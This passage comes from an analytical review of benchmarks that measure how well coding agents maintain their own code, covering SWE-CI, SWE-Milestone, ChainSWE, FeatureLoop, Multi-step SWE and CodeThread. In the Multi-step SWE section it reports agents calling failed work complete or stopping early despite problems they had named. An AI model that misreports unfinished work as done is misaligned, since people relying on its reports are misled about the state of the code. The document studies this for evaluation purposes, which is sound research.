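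The measure uses net counts, so an agent that repairs 40 tests and breaks 10 gets the same 0.6 as one that repairs 30 and breaks none. The measure is also coarse for some tasks, because each test is worth 0.2 when the base and target differ by only five tests.

EvoScore combines the rounds into one number, a weighted mean in which γ (gamma) sets how much more the later rounds count:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱ a(cᵢ) ÷ Σ γⁱ, summed over rounds i = 1 to N

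With γ at 1, all rounds count equally. With γ at 2, each round counts twice as much as the one before. In this invented case, one agent starts slowly and keeps improving, while the other starts well and then slips:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | EvoScore, γ = 1 | EvoScore, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

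Chen and colleagues intend values of γ above 1 to reward an agent that gives up some early speed for a design that is easier to extend. But over 20 rounds, a γ of 2 gives the last round half of the total weight and the last three rounds seven eighths. As γ rises, EvoScore approaches the share of the gap that the agent had closed by the end, regardless of how it did so.

EvoScore also depends on how many rounds are counted. An agent that scores 0.4, 0.8 and 1 and then stops has an EvoScore of 0.73 at γ = 1 if only those three rounds count. If its final score carries over to the 17 unused rounds, its EvoScore is 0.96.

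### Results for 18 models

Chen and colleagues tested 18 models from eight providers. Each provider's newer models always scored higher than its older ones, and the gains were largest for models released in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus models led throughout, and GLM-5 from the Chinese company Zhipu also did well.

When γ was set to give later rounds more weight, MiniMax, DeepSeek and GPT models moved up the rankings, Kimi and GLM models moved down, and Qwen, Doubao and Claude models stayed roughly where they were. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how much providers emphasize maintainability, and suspect that it comes from their training strategies.

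A slow start would have the same effect. Suppose one agent scores 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, and another scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. Both end at 0.6, but the first agent trails by 0.20 at γ = 1 and by only 0.11 at γ = 2. Where several models have similar scores, a change of that size could easily move an agent up the ranking even though its code is no easier to maintain.

Because net counts can hide broken tests, Chen and colleagues also report a zero-regression rate, the share of tasks in which an agent breaks no passing test in any round. For most models it was below 25%. Only two models, both from the Claude Opus series, exceeded 50%.

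This standard is severe. If an agent had a 7% chance of breaking something in each round, independently of the others, it would get through 20 rounds without a regression only 23% of the time. An agent that repairs the damage one round later still fails the task. The ban on running tests makes the standard harder to meet, since in ordinary use an agent would notice many of these failures before it finished. Run length also matters, because 20 rounds is only the maximum. At the same 7% per round, an agent that needed only four rounds would avoid regressions 75% of the time. If the Opus models reached the target sooner than the others, that alone would explain part of their lead.

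All of these results date from April 2026 or earlier. The dataset's page has no leaderboard, and nobody seems to have published SWE-CI scores for newer models. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, under a different protocol that let the agents run their own checks. It found broken earlier behaviour in only 3.3% of the features whose new behaviour worked.

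### Whether the score reflects maintainability

Chen and colleagues argue that maintainability shows only through successive changes, not in a single snapshot. An agent that structures its code badly should find each modification harder than the last and eventually fall behind. This is plausible, and it fits the reading of the ISO standard that treats maintainability as something maintainers experience. However, whether an agent keeps up or falls behind does not prove how well it structured its code.

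Skill can make up for poor structure. A careful agent working on the exporter with five scattered definitions may succeed as often as a more error-prone agent working on the version with its definitions in one place. EvoScore would rate the two agents equally, although a third maintainer would much rather inherit the second agent's code. Changing the model in SWE-CI changes both the maintainer and the code, so the score cannot separate the agent's skill from the code's maintainability.

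Progress would also tend to slow down in perfectly organised code. The architect picks the changes that repair the most tests first, so the work left for later rounds tends to be harder or to repair fewer tests. In the credit-note example, adding the missing module might repair 30 tests in the first round, and the next three rounds might repair 10, 5 and 3. The scores would then be 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.96.

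A sudden drop is also ambiguous, because it can come from broken behaviour in code that might be no harder to change than before. If the programmer misspells an import in a module that the whole program uses, dozens of tests may fail at once, and the programmer cannot run them to find out. One correction in the next round would make them all pass again. If the mistake happens in the last round, a γ of 2 gives that round half of the total weight.

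The fixed target also weakens the argument because no new requirements arrive during a run, whereas Chen and colleagues describe a codebase that must evolve as requirements arrive and interfaces change. In the example, all 50 failing tests are present from the start, and in each round the agent works on those that still fail, plus any tests it has broken. A design that made some unforeseen change easy would therefore get no credit for it in the score.

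Agents in SWE-CI also choose their own intermediate steps, so they take different routes to the target. After five rounds, one architect may have asked for credit notes and another for a new command-line option, so comparing two models in round six means comparing different tasks on different code. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) avoids this by using 98 human-verified milestones from projects' real histories.

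EvoScore measures how much of a known gap in tests a pair of agents closes and, depending on γ, how early. The agents build on their own earlier changes and don't run the code. Poor structure can lower the score, but so can a badly chosen requirement, a difficult remaining feature or an unnoticed bug. For a company that wants to leave a project to one agent for months, this combined result may be more useful than a measure of maintainability alone, because the agent would have to work with its own code anyway. A human team that took over after the twentieth round would learn little from the score about how much work they faced.

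SWE-CI cannot separate the effect of inherited code from other effects because it never repeats a round from better code. Pan and colleagues make this criticism of sequential benchmarks in general, including SWE-CI, and note that any of them could add runs that start from the developers' code, as their own paired design does. The repositories in SWE-CI contain the necessary material, with an average of 71 real commits between base and target. However, a fair match would be harder to find than in a benchmark with fixed steps, because an agent that has chosen its own route will rarely pass the same set of tests as any version the developers committed.

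## Chains of dependent tasks scored by tests

SWE-CI lets agents choose their own intermediate steps, but several newer benchmarks fix the steps in advance. Every agent gets the same changes to make and builds each one on its own earlier code, as in SlopCodeBench. Most of the changes come from the history of a real project or from successive versions of a published standard.

### Where the steps come from

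The simplest source of task chains is a project's pull requests, in the order developers made them. In *Beyond Isolated Tasks*, Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues (2026) built the SWE-STEPS benchmark from pull requests from the same period of a project's history. These pull requests may be unrelated, and only 48.7% of the resulting chains contain pull requests that depend on one another.

For *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) searched six existing collections of SWE-bench-style tasks for related bugs, those whose fixes touched the same files, functions or classes of one project. To confirm that a chain worked, they applied the developers' fixes in order and ran the tests after each one.

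A chain can impose an order that the work doesn't need. If a billing program gained credit notes in March and a new login page in April, an agent could build them in either order, but a feature that exports credit notes has to come after the credit notes. *SWE-Milestone*, which Deng and Chen introduced as *EvoClaw*, represents such dependencies as a graph. Language-model agents grouped each project's commits into milestones, each a coherent piece of functionality. One milestone depends on another if, for example, it edits lines added in the other or calls functions defined there. The milestones come from seven projects and have 109 dependencies between them.

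*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) takes many of its steps from specifications and release notes. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the Lua programming language and then upgrades it version by version to 5.5. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark called FeatureLoop. The researchers started each task from at least two public issues on a common theme and wrote further requirements around them.

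Task chains can also come from other sources. *SWE-Chain* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had agents update Python packages from one release to the next, and *WEAVE* (2026) describes how to recover dependency graphs from pull requests.

The benchmarks also differ in what an agent keeps from one step to the next. It may keep only its code, which it must then reread, or it may also keep the conversation in which it wrote that code. Evaluators can instead start a step from reference code in which the developers' own changes have completed all the earlier steps.

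| Benchmark | Size | Source of the steps | Carried forward | Also run from a clean start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Milestone | 98 milestones, 7 projects | Commits grouped by dependency | Code and conversation | Yes |
| ChainSWE | 304 bugs, 100 chains | Fixes that touch the same code | Code, with or without conversation | Yes |
| SWE-STEPS | 963 pull requests, 168 chains | Pull requests from one period | Code and conversation | Yes |
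| FeatureLoop | 61 tasks of 2 to 8 stages | Requirements written around public issues | Code and conversation | No |
| Multi-step SWE | 574 steps, 69 tasks | Mostly versions and releases | Code, usually with a handoff note | No |

### SWE-Milestone and the fall from 80% to 38%

In SWE-Milestone, an agent can start a milestone once it has submitted all the milestones that it depends on. Two quantities make up its score for each one. Recall is the share of fail-to-pass tests that now pass. Precision compares repairs with regressions:

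precision = (tests fixed + 1) ÷ (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. Suppose a milestone has ten fail-to-pass tests. An agent that fixes eight and breaks one test of older behaviour has a recall of 0.8, a precision of 0.9 and a score of 0.85. If it instead breaks 27 older tests, precision drops to 0.25 and the score to 0.38.

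The average milestone has 17 fail-to-pass tests and 6,218 pass-to-pass tests, so one faulty line in shared code can affect the score more than a new feature does. In three of the seven projects, milestones average between 1.1 and 2.2 fail-to-pass tests. An agent that fixes a milestone's only fail-to-pass test but breaks 12 other tests scores 0.25.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score in a continuous run, 38.03%, compared with scores above 80% when agents attempted milestones separately from a clean start. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% from clean starts and 21.1% when it built on its own work. The milestones and the measure were the same in both settings, so harder tasks don't explain the drop, but the settings differ in more than the quality of the inherited code.

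The way the researchers wrote the specifications helped produce the high separate scores. Annotators had a strong agent attempt each milestone from a clean start, examined the tests it failed and added details to the specification that the agent could not have inferred. After several rounds, strong models typically reached 80% to 90%. These revisions probably account for little of the fall, since the first round moved scores by about 5 points and the second by at most 2.

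The scoring probably has a larger effect. A test counts as broken if it passes in the reference code at the start of a milestone and fails after the agent's work. By that definition, a test that an agent breaks at its second milestone and never repairs would count against the agent again at each later milestone that includes the test, so one bug could lower a series of scores. This would help explain why, in the researchers' continuous runs, total recall kept growing almost steadily as agents added features, while precision soon levelled off.

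Agents in continuous runs also remember their earlier work, which can save effort. In the first half of a run, after the initial exploration, they typically needed about 17% fewer turns than they did for the same milestones from a clean start. The number of turns rose sharply only towards the end. Counting turns could therefore miss some of the extra work that badly organised code causes, because familiarity with the project offsets it.

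When Opus 4.6 broke a test, the researchers tracked that test through the rest of the run and had another model classify the original mistake. Faulty logic accounted for about 57% of the recorded events, and it often stopped later tests from running.

Some of the agents' working code also looks harder to change. In the command-line shell nushell, the developers' version of a type checker reports the type it expected as a structured value that other code can inspect. An agent's version passed all of its fail-to-pass tests, but it turned that value into plain text and left 35 lines of duplicate logic elsewhere. The score does not show whether this made any later milestone harder.

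### ChainSWE: carrying code without the conversation

Jin and colleagues tested the agent on every bug in three ways: from a clean start, on the agent's own code with a new conversation, and on that code with the old conversation. Nearly all chains contain three bugs. For two of the seven models, the table gives the share of bugs solved at each position in the chain, averaged over three methods of managing a long conversation.

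| | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, clean start | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.5, own code | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.5, own code and conversation | 61.9% | 44.7% | 37.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, clean start | 60.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, own code | 60.0% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, own code and conversation | 60.5% | 39.0% | 25.0% |

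The first column shows results for the first bug, where agents have nothing to inherit, and these are almost the same in all three settings. The later bugs are if anything easier than the first when agents begin from a clean start, so difficulty can't explain why agents do so much worse on them when building on their own code.

Across all seven models, the share of bugs solved fell from 58.9% with a clean start to 36.5% on the agents' own code. Keeping the conversation made almost no difference on average (36.9%), although it helped GPT-5.5. The paper's abstract cites a drop of up to 70%, which is the relative drop on the third bug, where average success fell from 68.4% to 20.6% when the software summarised long conversations.

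The results for whole chains suggest that most of the loss occurred in chains where the agent had already failed a bug. Agents solved every bug in 20.0% of chains from clean starts and in 17.0% when they built on their own code. If their working fixes had made the next bug much harder, the second figure would have been far lower. The three-point difference could come from code that is harder to change, mistakes that the tests missed, or chance.

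Failing one task can also automatically make an agent fail the next. A test for the first bug passes once the developers have fixed it, so it can be one of the second bug's pass-to-pass tests. An agent that never fixed the first bug would then fail the second task, even if it fixed the second bug correctly.

Jin and colleagues also estimate the effect of inherited code in another way. They took 663 failures on second and third bugs and checked whether the same model had solved the same bug from a clean start. It had in 318 cases (48%). They call these chain errors and attribute them to the agent's earlier changes. But agents don't give the same result every time. If an agent had a 50% chance of solving a bug from either starting point, half of its failures on its own code would count as chain errors, even though that code did no harm. Counting the opposite cases, in which the agent succeeds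 on its own code but fails from a clean start, would show how much of the 48% is chance. The overall fall is much firmer evidence, because it appeared in all 21 combinations of model and conversation method.

When the researchers could trace a chain error to a single shared file, the earlier fix had usually done too little. Such cases outnumbered fixes that had done too much by about nine to one. In a chain from the medical-imaging library MONAI, the developers' fix changed five files, while the agent changed only the two named in the issue. A later test then failed, although the agent had edited the right file correctly. In a chain from the hardware-design tool amaranth, the agent rewrote three files that the developers had not changed. The next bug involved two of those files, and all eight of its tests failed.

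The MONAI agent might not have been careless. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that later tests sometimes depend on work nobody could have inferred from the earlier issues. In that case, a clean start gives the agent preparatory work it had no reason to do itself.

### SWE-STEPS: confusion between requests

Shastry and colleagues report similar losses on their smallest set, which has 15 chains and 80 pull requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 53 of the 80 from clean starts but only 35 when it kept its code and conversation, a drop of 22.5 percentage points. The other four models dropped by between 7.5 and 20 points.

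Much of this may come from the conversation. Shastry and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro classify 45 of Sonnet 4.5's failures, and it attributed 20 (44.4%) to the agent working on an earlier request. In one chain from the data-analysis library pandas, the agent had to fix the function `json_normalize`, but it saw old test results in its working environment and went back to a feature from two pull requests before. This failure has little to do with how easy the code was to change.

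A smaller experiment with another harness, Aider, supports this. In one setting, the researchers cleared the conversation after each pull request and apparently kept the code. Gemini 2.5 Flash then passed 37.8% of the fail-to-pass tests, compared with 21.4% when it kept the conversation and 38.5% from clean starts. If these averages are right, clearing the conversation removed nearly all of the loss. But the paper's breakdown by project for this setting repeats numbers from another setting, so the reported figures may contain an error.

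Agents' performance on ChainSWE declined even with a new conversation. The choice of chains is a plausible reason, since every ChainSWE chain contains overlapping fixes, whereas about half of the SWE-STEPS chains contain no dependent pull requests.

Shastry and colleagues also used SonarQube to track cognitive complexity and estimated technical debt, and compared the agents' code with the developers'. In the conference abstract of *Beyond Isolated Tasks*, they write that agents steadily degrade the health of repositories, but the results by project are more mixed. Agents' code became more complex than the developers' in conan, haystack and moto, while in dvc and pandas the scores sometimes stayed flat or dropped. The researchers think this happened because agents failed to write code that the task needed. As with the smallest answers to contest problems, unfinished work can score well in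 SonarQube.

The comparison with developers is fairest when the agent finishes every task. Gemini 3 Pro completed all seven pull requests in haystack, building on its own earlier code, and the estimated technical debt in its code ended well above that in the developers' code. Most of the increase came in the final part of the chain, so there was little later work to test whether the extra debt mattered.

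### FeatureLoop: requests and corrections

Agents sometimes complete more tasks when they build in steps. Feng and colleagues gave 12 models the same 61 tasks in three ways, with the same final tests each time. Agents completed 40.3% of the tasks when they received all the requirements at once, 51.6% when the requirements arrived in stages, and 64.1% when they were also allowed up to two corrections per stage. Agents working in stages get more turns at the same program and can concentrate on one request at a time, which apparently outweighed any harm from building on their own code.

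That harm is still visible in the runs with corrections. Feng and colleagues rechecked requirements at later stages in 642 cases where they had already passed their tests, and found failures in 73 (11.4%). Of 733 stages that failed at first and received a correction, only 113 (15.4%) passed completely within two attempts.

The recovery rate is low partly because agents had already failed at all 733 stages that needed corrections, so these stages include a disproportionate number of hard requirements. Testing whether the agent's own code also made recovery harder would require giving the agent the same request on better code.

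Feng and colleagues examined all 263 runs that still failed at the end and assigned each a main cause, defined as the earliest mistake that could explain the failure. Loss of earlier behaviour was the main cause in only 13 runs (4.9%). Much more often, the new behaviour was wrong (70 runs) or the program would not build or run (69 runs).

Such a mistake can ruin all the later stages. In the chat program NextChat, Grok 4.6 repaired its first stage after a correction but introduced a crash while working on the second. It kept adding features in the four remaining stages without fixing the crash, and at the end only one of the six requirements worked. A single bug would be enough to produce this result, even in code that was otherwise easy to extend.

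Another 39 runs failed mainly because parts of the program held inconsistent versions of the same information. This inconsistency was the main cause of 32.4% of failures on the nine tasks that no model solved, but only 2.6% of failures on tasks that some models solved. It may have been in the agents' own code or in the human-written repositories they started from.

### Multi-step SWE: success at every step

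The steps in Multi-step SWE are much larger. Each has a time limit of two to four hours, and a first step can require a complete interpreter or database server. Tasks have 5 to 15 steps, averaging 8.3. An agent solves a task only if it passes every step.

Zeng and colleagues ran nine models four times on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 solved the whole task most often, in 18.5% of its runs, and passed 56.8% of the individual steps. For 38 of the 69 tasks, no model succeeded in any run.

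A low score of this kind is weak evidence of technical debt, because small chances of failure add up. If an agent has the same probability q of passing each step, independently of what happened before, it passes n steps in a row with probability

P = qⁿ

For n = 8.3, a q of about 0.82 gives the observed 18.5%. An agent could therefore get this score by failing about 18% of steps, even if its code never became harder to change. The score also depends heavily on task length. At 82% per step, the agent would solve 37% of five-step tasks and 5% of 15-step ones.

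The real failures were less evenly spread. Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of steps rather than 82%. If the steps were independent, that pass rate would give a solve rate below 1%, so its successes must have been concentrated in certain runs. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure.

This pattern could come from damaged code or from differences in task difficulty. Suppose that the agent has a 75% chance of passing each step in 40% of runs, and a 5% chance in the other 60% because the task is very hard for that model. Suppose also that the result of one step doesn't affect the next. The agent would then pass 69% of the steps after a success and 15% of those after a failure, which is almost exactly what Zeng and colleagues found.

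The results by position have a similar weakness, because the share of runs with no failure so far cannot rise as a run goes on. For Opus 5.5, that share fell from 54.7% in the first fifth of a task to 19.2% in the last. The share of individual steps passed is more informative. For all models together, it fell less, from 40.7% to 27.8%, and part of that decline may reflect harder requests near the end.

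In one task, agents write a program that executes transactions on the Ethereum blockchain and follows the network through 14 upgrades. Between 13 and 16 of the 36 runs passed each of the first seven steps. Only 3 to 6 passed each of the last three, which add complicated cryptographic functions. Three runs passed the thirteenth step but six passed the fourteenth, so at least three passed the fourteenth after failing the thirteenth.

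In 18 of the tasks, the agent must speed up parts of an existing library. In these tasks, 88.2% of the failed steps produced correct output and failed only because the code was not faster than the reference solution. An agent can fail several such steps without breaking anything or making the next part harder to speed up.

Many agents also stopped too soon. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the work complete and named no problem, and in another 26% it named a problem but stopped anyway. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. Agents often relied on their own tests or on the few public ones. When building a page-layout engine, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but sized some elements wrongly. The public tests had two cases for that kind of layout, and the hidden ones had 22.

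Some mistakes carried over from one step to the next. In a task on PDAL, a library for three-dimensional scanning data, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noticed that its program returned "not a number" where the documentation required zero. It accepted the result because the code from the previous release did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. The agent went wrong because the inherited code behaved incorrectly, not because its design was hard to correct.

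### What a clean start can separate

A clean start gives the same agent the same request and tests, but has it work from the reference code instead of the code it wrote in earlier steps. If the agent succeeds much more often this way, its additional failures in the chain come from something it carried forward, not from the difficulty of the step. That could be a broken feature, unfinished work, code that is hard to change or, in SWE-Milestone and SWE-STEPS, a confusing conversation.

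ChainSWE starts a new conversation for each bug, so earlier conversations can't affect later results. To rule out the effect of features broken in earlier steps as well, researchers would need to compare later steps only where the agent's code passes all the earlier tests. They would also need to repeat each run several times to average out chance.

The reference code also has a possibly unfair advantage because developers wrote the next change, and often its tests, with their own version of the program in mind. A test may depend on the name they chose for a helper function, as in the pylint task. Shastry and colleagues reduce this problem by telling agents which function names and arguments the tests expect.

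Zeng and colleagues avoid most of this problem because their tests use only a program's external interface, such as its commands or file formats. Clean starts in Multi-step SWE would therefore make an unusually fair comparison, and the paper lists them as future work. Zeng and colleagues already have a reference solution for every step, and Feng and colleagues have a working reference version for every stage of FeatureLoop.

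## CodeThread: the same task on human-written and agent-written code

When an agent does better from a clean start than on its own code, the two starting points can differ in everything the agent and the developers did at earlier steps. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) narrows the difference to a few functions. In its framework, CodeThread, an agent rewrites those functions in an otherwise unchanged repository, then attempts the same follow-on task on the developers' version and on the rewritten one.

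### Removing and restoring functions

CodeThread turns a task in the style of SWE-bench into a two-step experiment:

1. The researchers take the repository as it stood before the developers' fix and delete the bodies of certain functions, keeping their names and arguments.
2. A language model that can see the original code writes an issue asking for the missing functionality. It describes the arguments, return values, errors and edge cases and suggests steps, but does not quote the code.
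3. A coding agent restores the functions. The researchers keep its version only if every pass-to-pass test passes and every fail-to-pass test still fails.
4. The same model attempts the original benchmark issue twice, once on the human version and once on the agent version. The benchmark's own tests decide whether each attempt succeeds.

In the billing program, the researchers might delete the body of the function that totals an invoice, have an agent write a new one, and then ask for a change that adds discounts.

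The pass-to-pass tests remove versions in which the agent visibly broke something, and the fail-to-pass tests remove those in which it has already done the follow-on task. The task, the tests, the model and the rest of the repository are then the same for the human-written and agent-written versions. If the agent does worse on the agent-written version, neither the difficulty of the task nor an inherited test failure can be the reason. In a chain such as ChainSWE, by contrast, the agent's code often contains an earlier fix that failed.

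One of the paper's examples shows why the fail-to-pass requirement is necessary. In an older release of the astronomy library Astropy, a bug in the function `_cstack`, which joins two matrices, fills part of the result with ones instead of copying in the right-hand matrix. The issue that the language model wrote for restoring this function includes the instruction to copy in that matrix, as the corrected Astropy code does. An agent that followed that instruction would fix the bug in the first step, and the researchers would have to drop the task.

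The filter kept only about 51% of tasks for GLM 4.7 and 55% for MiniMax M2.5, according to the paper's appendix, although Patel and colleagues write that it retains "a large majority" of them. This could skew the results in either direction, because the filter removes the agents' worst versions, which broke existing tests, but also versions that happened to anticipate the next change.

### Results on the shared tasks

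The experiment started with 1,377 tasks from 78 repositories in ten programming languages. They came from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and FeatBench, a set of requests for new features. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 ran in the same harness, with a limit of 250 steps and $3 per task, and each made one attempt per condition.

To compare the models fairly, Patel and colleagues used the 406 tasks on which all four had passed the filter. Each cell in the table gives the resolve rate on the human version, then on the agent version. The last row combines the four benchmarks.

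| Benchmark (shared tasks) | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (99) | 71.7% / 66.7% | 62.6% / 61.6% | 65.7% / 62.6% | 74.7% / 68.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (32) | 53.1% / 50.0% | 46.9% / 50.0% | 62.5% / 59.4% | 65.6% / 62.5% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (259) | 46.3% / 38.6% | 39.0% / 39.8% | 45.2% / 32.0% | 43.6% / 36.7% |
| FeatBench (16) | 50.0% / 56.2% | 56.2% / 43.8% | 62.5% / 56.2% | 56.2% / 56.2% |
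| All (406) | 53.2% / 47.0% | 46.1% / 46.1% | 52.2% / 42.6% | 53.4% / 47.3% |

The resolve rate was lower on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5 did slightly better on agent-written code in Multilingual and Pro, as did Claude in FeatBench, and MiniMax did equally well on both versions in FeatBench. Across all models and tasks, the rate fell from 51.2% on human-written code to 45.8% on agent-written code, though GPT-5 solved 187 of the 406 tasks on each version.

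Many of the individual cells mean very little because they reflect only one or two tasks. Every change on Multilingual comes from a single task, as does Claude's 6.2-point gain on FeatBench, and GPT-5's 12.5-point fall there comes from two. The results also depend on which tasks are included. Claude lost 1.4 points on all 215 Verified tasks that passed its own filter, compared with 5.1 on the shared tasks. GLM's loss on Multilingual grows from 3.1 points to 13.8 when its other tasks are included.

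Agents' results also vary from one run to the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified and found that a single-run score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen. CodeThread's score drops on Verified are no larger than about 6 points and come from a fifth as many tasks.

The overall result is much harder to attribute to chance. Across all tasks that passed each model's filter, the two versions led to different outcomes in 454 cases. The agent succeeded only on the human-written version in 292 of them (64.3%) and only on the agent-written version in 162. If authorship made no difference, the split should be close to even. The cases aren't fully independent, because the same task can appear up to four times, once per model, but that is unlikely to explain such a large imbalance.

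An earlier conference abstract of the study, *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, states that agent code "consistently" leads to more failures. The full paper's "more often" describes the results better, because four cells show no fall.

The average fall was 4.1 points for bug fixes, 6.3 for new features and 8.2 for refactoring. Patel and colleagues note that agents generally find refactoring and edits to several files harder than local fixes. The amount of agent-written code may also contribute, because the refactoring tasks all come from SWE-Bench Pro, where the agent restored an average of 5.5 functions per task, compared with 1.6 in Verified. The refactoring figure represents a net loss of only 23 successes in 280 pairs of attempts, and 11 of those came from GLM.

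### What predicts which version wins

Patel and colleagues then looked for properties that distinguish the tasks won by the human version from those won by the agent version. They used logistic regression, a form of regression analysis for outcomes with two possible values, on the 405 split cases with complete data:

log(odds that the human version wins) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₂x₁₂

Each x is one of 12 features, and the analysis also adjusts for the benchmark and the model. A one-unit rise in a feature multiplies the odds by e to the power b, which is the feature's odds ratio. A ratio above 1 favours the human version.

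Eight of the features are differences in static metrics between the two sides, four for the inherited code and four for the code after the follow-on edit. Two more measure how much the two follow-on attempts overlap in the files and functions they edited. Another is whether the agent had changed how a function checks its inputs or handles errors. The last is the other three models' success rate on the task, which indicates how easy the task is.

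| Feature | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Inherited code: cyclomatic complexity | 0.92 (0.53–1.61) |
| Inherited code: cognitive complexity | 1.00 (0.67–1.48) |
| Inherited code: Halstead volume | 1.03 (0.69–1.53) |
| Inherited code: lines | 0.92 (0.53–1.61) |
| Changed input or error handling | 1.83 (1.15–2.92) |
| More lines after the follow-on edit | 1.88 (1.02–3.46) |
| Easier task | 1.42 (1.12–1.78) |

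None of the four metrics for the inherited code helped predict which version would win. This is one of the more direct tests of static metrics on agents' code, because the outcome is success at a later change and the two versions do the same job. But the intervals are wide enough to allow a moderate effect in either direction. The two versions also had the same function names and arguments, and the agent worked from suggested steps, so their structure may not have differed much, which would limit how well any of the metrics could predict the outcome.

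A larger follow-on edit may be a sign that the agent is struggling, since it may write more code before it fails. The result for easy tasks is what one would expect if inheriting agent-written code causes a fixed share of otherwise successful attempts to fail. Suppose that share is one in ten. On a task that the agent solves 95% of the time from human code, successes on only the human version would outnumber successes on only the agent version by about 3.2 to 1. On a task that it solves 30% of the time from human code, the ratio would be only about 1.2 to 1.

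Input and error handling is therefore the only specific property of the agent's code that predicted the outcome. Its odds ratio of 1.83 corresponds to the chance that a split favors the human version rising from 50% to 65%. The evidence is suggestive but not strong, because with 12 features there is a 46% chance that at least one will look significant by luck if the tests are independent. Only the result for easy tasks would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

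### Changes in input and error handling

The category covers three kinds of change. The agent may add or remove a check that stops a function from running on some inputs. It may silently replace a missing or invalid value with a default. Or it may raise, catch or pass on errors differently.

Such a change can be harmless at first but make later work harder. Suppose the original invoice function accepts any price, and the agent's version rejects negative ones. The old tests pass because none uses a negative price, and many reviewers would welcome the check. When a customer asks for credit notes, which contain negative amounts, a maintainer of the agent's version has to find the check and change it.

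Patel and colleagues describe a TypeScript example from their data. The developers' code for an option in a user interface had no "disabled" property, but the agent added one when it restored the code, so clicking the option no longer opened its dialog box. The version still passed the filter, so the existing tests evidently didn't cover this. In the follow-on task, the agent kept the property and also added it to a new option. All nine follow-on tests failed because the dialog never appeared. One extra property adds no branches and hardly any volume, so a static metric would barely change.

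The example also shows a limit of the design. Patel and colleagues treat the restored functions as functionally equivalent to the originals because both pass the same tests, but here the dialog was broken before the follow-on task began. In another example, written in Go, the developers' function stores the latest heartbeat (a signal that a program is still running) when no error occurs. The agent's version returns without storing it, and the follow-on code later returns an empty date. The agents in these examples inherited faults that the tests had missed, so CodeThread's 5.5-point fall includes the effect of broken code as well as any effect of working code that is hard to change. SWE-Maintain, which also relies on tests to rule out broken code, found no measurable disadvantage once an agent's code passed all earlier tests.

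The agents may not have caused all of the differences. The issue for restoring Astropy's `_cstack` includes an instruction to raise a `ModelDefinitionError` if the two inputs don't fit together. Neither the old nor the corrected version of the function raises that error itself, so an agent that followed the instruction would introduce a difference in error handling. The developers also wrote their functions with knowledge of the project, while the agent worked largely from another model's description of them. Researchers could measure how much of the gap comes from lost information by having human developers restore the functions from the same descriptions.

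A language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, labelled the changes. A human auditor agreed with 48 of 50 sampled labels on whether a change belonged in the category, but could see the model's answer and reasoning, which makes agreement more likely. With labels from a second model, Kimi K2.6, the odds ratio was 1.70 and still statistically significant.

### How much of the fall the analysis explains

Even with all the features, the regression predicts the winner poorly. Its McFadden R² is 0.069, where 0 means the features add nothing beyond the overall split and 1 means perfect prediction. A forecast based only on the human version's 64.7% win rate in these cases would give the actual outcomes a geometric mean probability of 52%. The full regression raises this to about 55%.

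Patel and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V4 Pro check whether the differences had caused the failures. It examined 262 of the 292 cases in which the agent succeeded only on the human version. They left out the other 30 because the agent's functions differed from the developers' only in style.

| Was the failure due to the agent's earlier difference? | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 54 | 20.6% |
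| No | 195 | 74.4% |
| Unclear | 12 | 4.6% |
| Not applicable, because the model recorded a pass | 1 | 0.4% |

In the main text, Patel and colleagues call the 74.4% "the remaining" cases, although the two percentages add up to only 95%. The other 13 cases are the unclear ones and the recorded pass, and the pass shouldn't be there because this group is supposed to contain only failures. The 54 traced failures also cover every kind of difference, including the format of returned values and a different algorithm, so fewer than 54 may be due to input or error handling.

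Only about a fifth of the failures were traced to the inherited code, probably because many of the others have no cause there. In 162 cases, the agent succeeded only on the agent-written version. If chance alone produced those, it should also have produced about 162 of the 292 cases where the agent succeeded only on the human-written version. That would leave roughly 130 cases as the effect of authorship, and the 54 traced failures would be about two-fifths of them. This estimate is rough because agent-written code may have helped in some of the 162 cases.

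The difference remained unchanged after the follow-on edit in 225 of the 262 cases (85.9%), and the agent fully corrected it in only 18. Patel and colleagues suggest that such differences could accumulate over longer chains, but their experiment stops after one follow-on task and doesn't test this.

### What the swap leaves out

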